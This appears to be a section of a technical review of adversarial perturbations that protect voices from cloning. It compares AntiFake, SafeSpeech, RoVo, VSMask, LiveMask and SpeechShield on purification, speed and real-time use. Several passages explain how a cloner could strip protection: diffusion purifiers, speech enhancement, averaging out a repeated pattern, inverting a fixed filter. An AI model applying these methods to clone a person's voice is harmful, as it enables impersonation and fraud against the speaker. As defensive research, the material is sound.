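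### A defender who knows the purifier

A defender could try to include the purifier in the optimisation so that the perturbation still works after cleaning. The main difficulty is calculating the gradient, which takes a lot of computation and is unstable because a diffusion model processes the recording many times and adds fresh randomness.

Fan and colleagues tried two ways to approximate the gradient through the purifier. One runs the whole purifier but computes the gradient as if the purifier returned the recording unchanged, averaging over several runs to reduce the effect of randomness. The other calculates gradients through the first purification stage without storing every intermediate result, which saves memory.

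They tested both with AttackVC as the protection and DiffVC as the synthesizer. Even when the first approximation averaged over 15 runs, Resemblyzer accepted more than 80% of the clones after PhonePuRe. In the main test, where the defender ignored purification, it accepted 93.5% for the same combination. Knowing the purifier therefore seems to have helped the defender somewhat, but most of the clones were still accepted.

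The result is discouraging for defenders, but it doesn't show that the task is impossible. The test didn't include AntiFake, and both methods only approximated the effect of the full purifier. Fan and colleagues note that stronger attacks have broken diffusion-based purification of images, and that splitting long recordings into chunks might make similar methods practical for speech. But even a successful version would depend on guessing which purifier the cloner will use.

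### Why a standard denoiser did so little against SPEC

Jin and colleagues reached the more reassuring conclusion that simple denoising is generally not enough to evade protection. They protected recordings with SPEC, the version of SafeSpeech without a loss term for sound quality, then processed them with DEMUCS, a widely used network that removes background noise and room echo. Denoising slightly reduced the distortion for some synthesizers, but in most cases the clones remained clearly worse than clones of unprotected recordings, in both similarity and predicted quality.

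This is compatible with Fan and colleagues' findings because the protection and the cleaner were both different. SPEC's perturbation works through a whole synthesizer and leaves the recording extremely noisy. A denoiser may lower that noise without recovering the voice. DEMUCS also targets everyday noise and echo, while PhonePuRe has a stage that repairs the details a synthesizer needs.

Kim and colleagues tested AntiFake against four speech-enhancement methods, which are ordinary tools for making noisy speech clearer. In their test of three combined encoders on Tortoise, enhancement cut the share of clones that Resemblyzer rejected from about 85% to between 4.5% and 38%, depending on the method. Removing AntiFake's perturbation therefore doesn't require a specialised purifier, which suggests that the kind of protection explains part of the difference between the two studies. Loudness alone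 probably doesn't explain it, because AntiFake's recordings were also very noisy in Kim and colleagues' other tests.

The measured protection depends heavily on the verifier. After one of the enhancement methods was applied to recordings protected with AntiFake, Resemblyzer rejected only 3.0% of the clones SV2TTS made from them, while Microsoft Azure rejected 95.8%. Azure had already rejected 68.1% of SV2TTS's clones when the recordings were unprotected, so its high rejection rate is a poor measure of how much of the perturbation survived.

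Zhang and colleagues describe SafeSpeech as highly robust to a cloner who removes perturbations, alters the training data or tries to recover the original speech by optimisation. The DEMUCS test gives this claim some independent support, at least for SPEC. Before any cleaning, SPEC was only slightly more protective than random noise, so comparing the two after the same denoising would show how much of the protection that remains comes from the optimised perturbation.

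### Changing the speech instead of adding noise

Kim and colleagues argue that enhancement can remove AntiFake's perturbation because the perturbation is a separate signal added to the waveform. Their method, RoVo, instead converts the recording into a neural audio codec's internal representation, perturbs that representation, and decodes it back into sound. This mixes the changes into the speech itself, so an enhancer trained to separate speech from noise has more trouble removing them.

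The optimisation alternates between two aims. It first moves the speaker embedding towards that of another person. Once the distance to the target falls below a threshold, it starts to increase the signal-to-noise ratio to improve the sound, and returns to the embedding if the distance grows too large again. (The printed algorithm adds the sign of the gradient in both phases. This would raise the signal-to-noise ratio as intended but move the embedding away from its target, so the first phase should presumably subtract it.)

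The next table compares RoVo and AntiFake on Tortoise. RoVo used a single loss here instead of alternating, to make the comparison fairer. The ranges cover the four enhancement methods.

| Method and verifier | Clones rejected before enhancement | Clones rejected after enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| AntiFake, ECAPA-TDNN | about 93% | 43% to 75% |
| RoVo, ECAPA-TDNN | 91% | 80% to 85% |
| AntiFake, Resemblyzer | about 85% | 4.5% to 38% |
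| RoVo, Resemblyzer | 72% | 41% to 69% |

RoVo keeps more of its protection. In some tests on other synthesizers, enhancement even increased the share of clones that the verifiers rejected. Kim and colleagues found that the enhancers further distorted the RoVo-protected recordings instead of restoring them.

But RoVo also changes how the speaker sounds. In a study with 100 native English speakers, only about half of the ratings described a protected recording as very or somewhat similar to the original voice. After enhancement, about 80% described it as somewhat or very different. The main cause is the perturbation rather than the codec, because recordings that passed through the codec without a perturbation had a predicted MOS of 4.53, compared with 1.97 to 2.91 for those with one.

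RoVo's robustness is less impressive because its protected recordings sound like another person. Such a recording will still mislead a speaker encoder after denoising, but it fails the basic requirement that people recognise the speaker, and many speakers wouldn't want to publish it. About 73% of the ratings of RoVo's clones were "very different", and the protection lasted after enhancement, when 67% still were.

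ClearMask also avoids adding a separate layer of noise, and Wang and colleagues say that it resists attempts to recover the original speech. This is somewhat plausible because a denoiser can't simply subtract a perturbation that consists of missing frequency bands, an altered tone and short echoes. But removing echoes is a standard task for speech enhancement, and a generative model could fill in missing bands with likely speech. ClearMask's advantage over added noise may therefore be smaller against a generative purifier than against an ordinary denoiser.

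### A published recording stays as it is

In 2023, Yu and colleagues acknowledged that future purification methods might remove AntiFake's perturbation without prior knowledge of the speaker. PhonePuRe, a purification method, appeared two years later. A cloner who had saved a protected clip in the meantime could now clean it, and the speaker could not update that copy.

Ning Zhang, one of AntiFake's creators, expects adversarial perturbations to remain effective, but says in WashU Engineering's *Defending your voice against deepfakes* that "the engineering specifics may need to shift". A new perturbation can protect only recordings that people publish or replace after it becomes available. A platform that kept the clean originals could protect its own copies again, but not copies users had already downloaded.

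The defender has to choose a perturbation before publishing, without knowing what removal methods will exist when someone tries to clone the voice. The cloner can keep a clip for years, try each new purifier on it and use whichever clone sounds best. Adult voices usually change slowly, so a clone made from an old clip may still fool a relative or a bank.

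## Speed, live speech and recordings left unprotected

A perturbation protects only the recordings that contain it, and someone has to add it before a cloner gets a copy. This is practical for a single short clip but much harder for long videos, live calls and recordings that other people post.

### How long the optimisation takes

AntiFake's 1,000 iterations took an average of 197 seconds per clip on an RTX 3090, a high-end consumer graphics card. The clips averaged about 4.6 seconds, so each second of speech took roughly 43 seconds to protect. At that rate, a ten-minute video would take about seven hours, though Yu and colleagues consider the time per clip fast. These times don't include the time a user spends rating target voices and checking the clone.

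Xu timed AntiFake again in 2026 on an A100, a data-centre GPU, with one encoder instead of four. The table shows the seconds needed per recording.

| Synthesizer | Silence-the-Mimic, 80 iterations | AntiFake, 80 iterations | AntiFake, 1,000 iterations | Voice Guard, 4,500 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SoVITS | 1.0 | 2.6 | 38.3 | 30.9 |
| FreeVC | 2.0 | 3.1 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| QuickVC | 1.8 | 3.1 | 42.6 | 79.7 |
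| TriAAN-VC | 4.0 | 5.1 | 57.5 | 156.3 |

When both run for 80 iterations, Silence-the-Mimic is only about 1.6 times as fast as AntiFake, so most of its speed advantage comes from needing fewer iterations. AntiFake can also stop after 80, but its recordings then sound worse.

Long optimisation runs can also make a perturbation transfer less well. Wang and colleagues noticed this while developing ClearMask. Later in the optimisation, the loss kept falling for some encoders but stalled or rose for others. ClearMask therefore stops when an encoder's loss has not fallen for a set number of iterations. It takes about a minute per recording.

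None of these methods suits a phone call, even when processing takes one second per clip, because the optimisation can't start until the speaker has finished the clip.

### Predicting the perturbation for speech not yet spoken

*Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* addresses the same problem for people who want to block automatic transcription. By the time a program has computed a perturbation for the last few words, the speaker is already saying something else. The paper therefore trains a network to forecast the perturbation that will work best on the upcoming sound.

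*VSMask* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adapted this idea to voice cloning. Before any call, the defender collects a few clean recordings of the speaker, chooses a target voice, and trains a network against the speaker encoder of one known synthesizer. The network receives the mel-spectrogram of recent speech and outputs a perturbation for the speech that follows. Its training loss has the same form as AttackVC's.

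Suppose the network analyses two seconds of speech at a time, has a tenth of a second to compute, and outputs half a second of perturbation. Two seconds into the call, it uses the speech so far to predict a perturbation for the speech between 2.1 and 2.6 seconds. The window then moves forward by half a second, so at 2.5 seconds the network predicts the perturbation for 2.6 to 3.1 seconds, and so on. The speech isn't delayed as long as each prediction takes less than a tenth of a second. The network can do this without knowing the next words, presumably because the speaker's voice changes much less than the words do.

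This leaves the first 2.1 seconds unprotected, which could be enough audio to clone the voice. VSMask covers this gap with a fixed "header", a perturbation that the defender optimises in advance over many opening clips so that it works whatever the speaker says.

VSMask was trained on three synthesizers, and none of their clones fooled the verifiers or listeners. The defender had full access to all three, which is unrealistic for a call with a stranger. Wang and colleagues also played the perturbation through a loudspeaker while someone was talking, to protect against a hidden recorder in the room. They report that this worked, although everyone in the room would hear the perturbation too.

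VSMask makes its noise less noticeable by allowing smaller changes between 1.6 and 4 kHz, where hearing is most sensitive, and larger ones elsewhere. The noise still seems to be a problem, because the same group's later ClearMask paper rates VSMask's audio quality as "low".

### Repeating one pattern

A simpler option is to compute one perturbation per speaker and reuse it for all of that speaker's audio. Wang and colleagues tried repeating a short pattern along the recording before they settled on prediction. The short pattern worked only when it was loud, because it had few values to adjust. A longer pattern tended to overfit the training recordings.

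*Enkidu* (2025) nevertheless uses this approach, learning a frequency-domain pattern from a speaker's recordings in advance and tiling it along new recordings of any length. Applying the pattern takes little more than addition, so almost any device could do it in real time. But a system that works on spectrogram frames still has to wait for each frame to fill, which usually takes tens of milliseconds.

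Enkidu's speed is of little use if its pattern doesn't protect the voice. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it protected voices less well than somewhat louder random noise on all 18 synthesizers, and the recordings it altered sounded nearly as bad as those with the noise.

### Applying a fixed filter

LiveMask, the live version of ClearMask, changes the speech with a filter and a short reverberation. Wang and colleagues prepare both from 150 seconds of samples of the speaker's voice. For the filter, they choose 16 narrow frequency bands whose removal most changes the mel-spectrograms across all the samples. For the reverberation, they then optimise one 30-millisecond impulse response that moves the embeddings of all the samples towards another speaker. The optimisation uses more iterations and a lower learning rate than ClearMask, because the result has to work on sentences the speaker hasn't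 said yet. LiveMask leaves out ClearMask's style transfer, which needs the complete recording.

During a call, the device deletes the 16 bands and adds the reverberation. At 48,000 samples per second, a 30-millisecond impulse response has 1,440 values, so each second of speech takes about 69 million multiplications (48,000 × 1,440). Wang and colleagues estimate that a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, can do more than 40 times as many per second.

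The reported delay of about 30 milliseconds is the length of the impulse response rather than a measurement. Reverberation uses only current and past samples, so it doesn't have to delay the speech. Deleting the bands may take longer, because a standard spectrogram with 1,025 bands at 48 kHz needs a window of about 43 milliseconds. Either delay would be acceptable on a call.

The next table shows the share of clones that ECAPA-TDNN rejected. LiveMask had not used any of the three synthesizers' encoders as surrogates.

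| Protection | YourTTS | DiffVC | AGAIN-VC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 6.6% | 11.3% |
| VSMask | 70.8% | 66.0% | 85.8% |
| LiveMask, deleted bands only | 70.2% | 62.6% | 79.4% |
| LiveMask, reverberation only | 83.5% | 89.4% | 93.6% |
| LiveMask, both | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |

On these unfamiliar synthesizers, VSMask's trained network did barely better than deleting 16 fixed bands, which requires no speaker encoder. The full version of LiveMask did much better, and ECAPA-TDNN also rejected 98.8% of ElevenLabs's clones and 97.4% of Play.ht's. With YourTTS, protection was at least 99% for Mandarin and Spanish speech and stayed above 97% when the audio was sampled at only 16 kHz.

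LiveMask's recordings have a predicted MOS of 3.01 and an STOI of 0.59, both slightly below ClearMask's. That STOI suggests that some words would be hard to follow, a bigger problem in a conversation than in a video that people can replay.

### Starting from a learned perturbation

*SpeechShield* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines a fixed perturbation with a little live optimisation. It mainly targets cloners who fine-tune a synthesizer on someone's speech. Like SafeSpeech, it optimises through BERT-VITS2 and aims to make the cloned speech unusable. One of its losses adds energy at the first six harmonics, the multiples of a voice's pitch that help give it its character. Another fills the gaps between them so that the harmonics stand out less.

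SpeechShield changes a compressed representation of the recording, which a decoder turns back into a waveform. It searches in advance for a good starting perturbation for one speaker. It optimises the perturbation for 180 steps on each recording in a batch, moves the shared starting point part of the way towards the average result, then repeats with another batch. For example, if the starting point is 0 and three recordings end at 2, 4 and 6, the average is 4, so a learning rate of 0.5 moves the starting point to 2.

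For new speech, SpeechShield starts from this perturbation and needs only a few more steps. On an A800 data-centre GPU, it reached the required protection in seven steps and 1.9 seconds on clips averaging 3.4 seconds, while AntiFake took about 24 seconds. Most of the saving comes from the learned starting point. Without it, SpeechShield needed 60 steps, or 100 when it also worked on the waveform directly. Liu and colleagues found that SafeSpeech took three to six times as long as the speech lasted, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as capable of real-time protection. Liu and colleagues set strict protection thresholds, so a weaker setting could be faster.

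A program that processes speech faster than people speak can still cause a long delay. It has to wait for the whole 3.4-second clip and then compute for 1.9 seconds, so the first word arrives 5.3 seconds late. With a 0.9-second clip and five steps, the delay would be about 1.55 seconds. Either delay is acceptable in a livestream, where viewers don't expect an immediate reply, but even the shorter one would make a phone call awkward.

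Clones made by fine-tuning on LibriTTS recordings had an average similarity to the speaker of 0.09 with SpeechShield, 0.20 with AntiFake and 0.44 with random noise. SpeechShield's protection also survived MP3 compression, which raised similarity only slightly. In ten trials of zero-shot cloning with Seed-VC, the clones still had a similarity of 0.79, so the standard version offered almost no protection. Adding a loss on a speaker encoder's output reduced this to 0.19, which suggests that a defender still has to attack speaker embeddings to stop zero-shot cloning.

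The protection severely degrades audio quality. The SNR is about −2.5 dB, so the difference between the protected and original waveforms has nearly 1.8 times the power of the speech. Harmless timing shifts from the decoder could account for part of this difference, but the software's naturalness score was also only 2.12, compared with 3.23 for the random-noise baseline.

### Can a cloner subtract a fixed perturbation?

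Reusing a perturbation saves time, but it gives the cloner many copies to study. Wang and colleagues objected to repeated patterns because a cloner can record the pattern during a pause in speech and then remove it.

A cloner can remove a repeating pattern even if the speech has no pauses. Suppose a one-second pattern repeats throughout the audio at an SNR of 8.1 dB, the level of Enkidu's perturbation in Jin and colleagues' tests. The speech then has about 2.5 times the pattern's amplitude. The cloner cuts the audio into one-second pieces and averages them. The pattern is identical in every piece, so it keeps its full strength, but the speech varies, so its amplitude is divided by roughly the square root of the number of pieces. With 100 pieces, the speech left in the average has about 2.5/10, or a quarter, of the pattern's amplitude. Subtracting this average from each piece removes the pattern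 and leaves a faint jumble of speech with about 6% of the pattern's power.

This takes less than two minutes of audio, which could come from several recordings. Shifting the pattern by random amounts or varying its volume would make the calculation harder, but the cloner could still search for the right alignment. VSMask's opening header has a similar weakness, since every call starts with it. The part VSMask predicts changes with the speech, so averaging wouldn't recover it.

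LiveMask adds no separate signal to subtract, but a cloner could try to reverse its reverberation. If the filter halves the strength of a frequency in every recording, doubling the strength at that frequency restores it. The main difficulty is estimating how the voice sounded before filtering. Comparing the recordings with average speech would give a rough estimate, and one clean clip of the speaker would give a better one. The deleted bands contain nothing to amplify, but a generative model might fill them in because each is only about 23 Hz wide.

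Wang and colleagues tested a cloner who tried and failed to reverse ClearMask's reverberation. They attribute the failure partly to ClearMask's style transfer, which LiveMask doesn't use. ClearMask also adjusts its reverberation for each recording, so the cloner couldn't combine evidence from several recordings, as a cloner attacking LiveMask could.

SpeechShield's fixed starting perturbation should be harder to average out, because the decoder turns it into a different sound in each recording. Liu and colleagues used it without any live steps and then applied the denoiser DEMUCS. The share of wrongly transcribed words in the clones fell from about 70% to 60%, leaving much of the damage in place. But DEMUCS processes each recording separately, so it can't exploit their shared perturbation. A fairer test would let the cloner train a remover on dozens of the speaker's protected recordings.

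### One clean clip is enough

A cloner who finds an unprotected recording has no perturbation to remove. In Jin and colleagues' tests, clones improved little once the reference reached about 8 to 12 seconds, so a clean ten-second clip is nearly as useful for zero-shot cloning as a much longer one. If someone has protected 19 of their 20 public recordings, a cloner can still use the twentieth, even without knowing which it is, by cloning the voice from each recording and keeping the best result.

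Most people can't protect every recording of themselves. A friend may post a wedding video, an employer may publish a webinar, and old clips may stay online for years. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that a cloner may have trouble linking an unlabelled recording to the right person. They advise people to choose carefully what they publish, untag themselves or ask for recordings to be taken down, and use privacy laws where possible. These steps are sensible, but they would help just as much without AntiFake.

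Live protection is useful because a cloner can otherwise phone the victim and record the call. It must run on the victim's own device, though, and extra software is hard to add to an ordinary phone call. Liu and colleagues suggest installing SpeechShield as a virtual sound card, which would suit calls and streams on a computer.

The effect of mixing clean and protected speech is less clear when the cloner fine-tunes a synthesizer. Liu and colleagues trained one on speech from one protected and four unprotected speakers, and the protected speaker's similarity rose only from 0.13 to 0.24. But the clean speech came from other people, so the result doesn't show how much a few clean clips of the victim would help the cloner.

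### What several protected clips reveal

Even if every recording has protection, a cloner can combine them. Yu and colleagues' untested answer is to give all of a person's recordings the same target. A simple model shows when this should work. Write the embedding of protected clip i in the cloner's encoder as

eᵢ = (1 − a)v + a·t + nᵢ

where v is the real voice, t is the target, a is how far the perturbation moves the embedding towards the target, and nᵢ is an error that differs between clips. Averaging many clips cancels much of the error but leaves the rest. If a = 1, the average approaches the target and reveals nothing about the real voice.

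Suppose the perturbation moves the embedding only 40% of the way from v = (1, 0, 0), the real voice, to t = (0, 1, 0), and the errors in two clips are +1 and −1 in the third position. The clips' embeddings are then (0.6, 0.4, 1) and (0.6, 0.4, −1), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.49 to the real voice. Their average is (0.6, 0.4, 0), with a similarity of 0.83. Averaging could therefore produce a successful clone from two clips that each fail on their own. If the perturbation moves the embedding 80% of the way, averaging raises the similarity only from 0.15 to 0.24.

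A shared target therefore helps only if the recordings get close to it in the cloner's encoder. They may not do so reliably, since only 13.6% of the clones made from AntiFake-protected recordings sounded like the target speaker.

Yu and colleagues also argue that longer recordings pose no special problem, because the encoder turns a clip of any length into an embedding of the same size. That may be true of the strength of the protection, but longer recordings take more computation to protect. In its announcement, Washington University in St. Louis described AntiFake as a tool for short clips that could be extended to longer recordings and music.

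### Availability and use

Yu and colleagues have released AntiFake's code, so anyone with suitable hardware and some technical skill can run it. The 24 people in their user study gave it a mean score of 87.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where about 68 is average. The researchers provided the recordings and instructions, so the score is weak evidence of how easily people could install it at home.

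The university's technology-transfer office also lists Yu and colleagues' method in a February 2025 entry that mentions a patent application. The entry describes tests on a market-leading synthesizer and "five other black box synthesizers", but the published study used five synthesizers in total, and only ElevenLabs was a true black box.

Ning Zhang's group won a share of the $35,000 first prize in the US Federal Trade Commission's Voice Cloning Challenge in April 2024 (Science News Explores, *A new tool could guard against deepfake voice scams*). The group's entry, *DeFake*, describes a working prototype and argues that social media and streaming companies are better placed than individuals to apply the protection.

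Platforms have good reason to add the protection themselves, since they could protect uploads by default, including a wedding video posted by a friend, and process old recordings without asking each speaker to do anything. But they would need a much faster method than the original AntiFake. There seems to be no public record of a platform applying AntiFake or a similar perturbation to its users' uploads.
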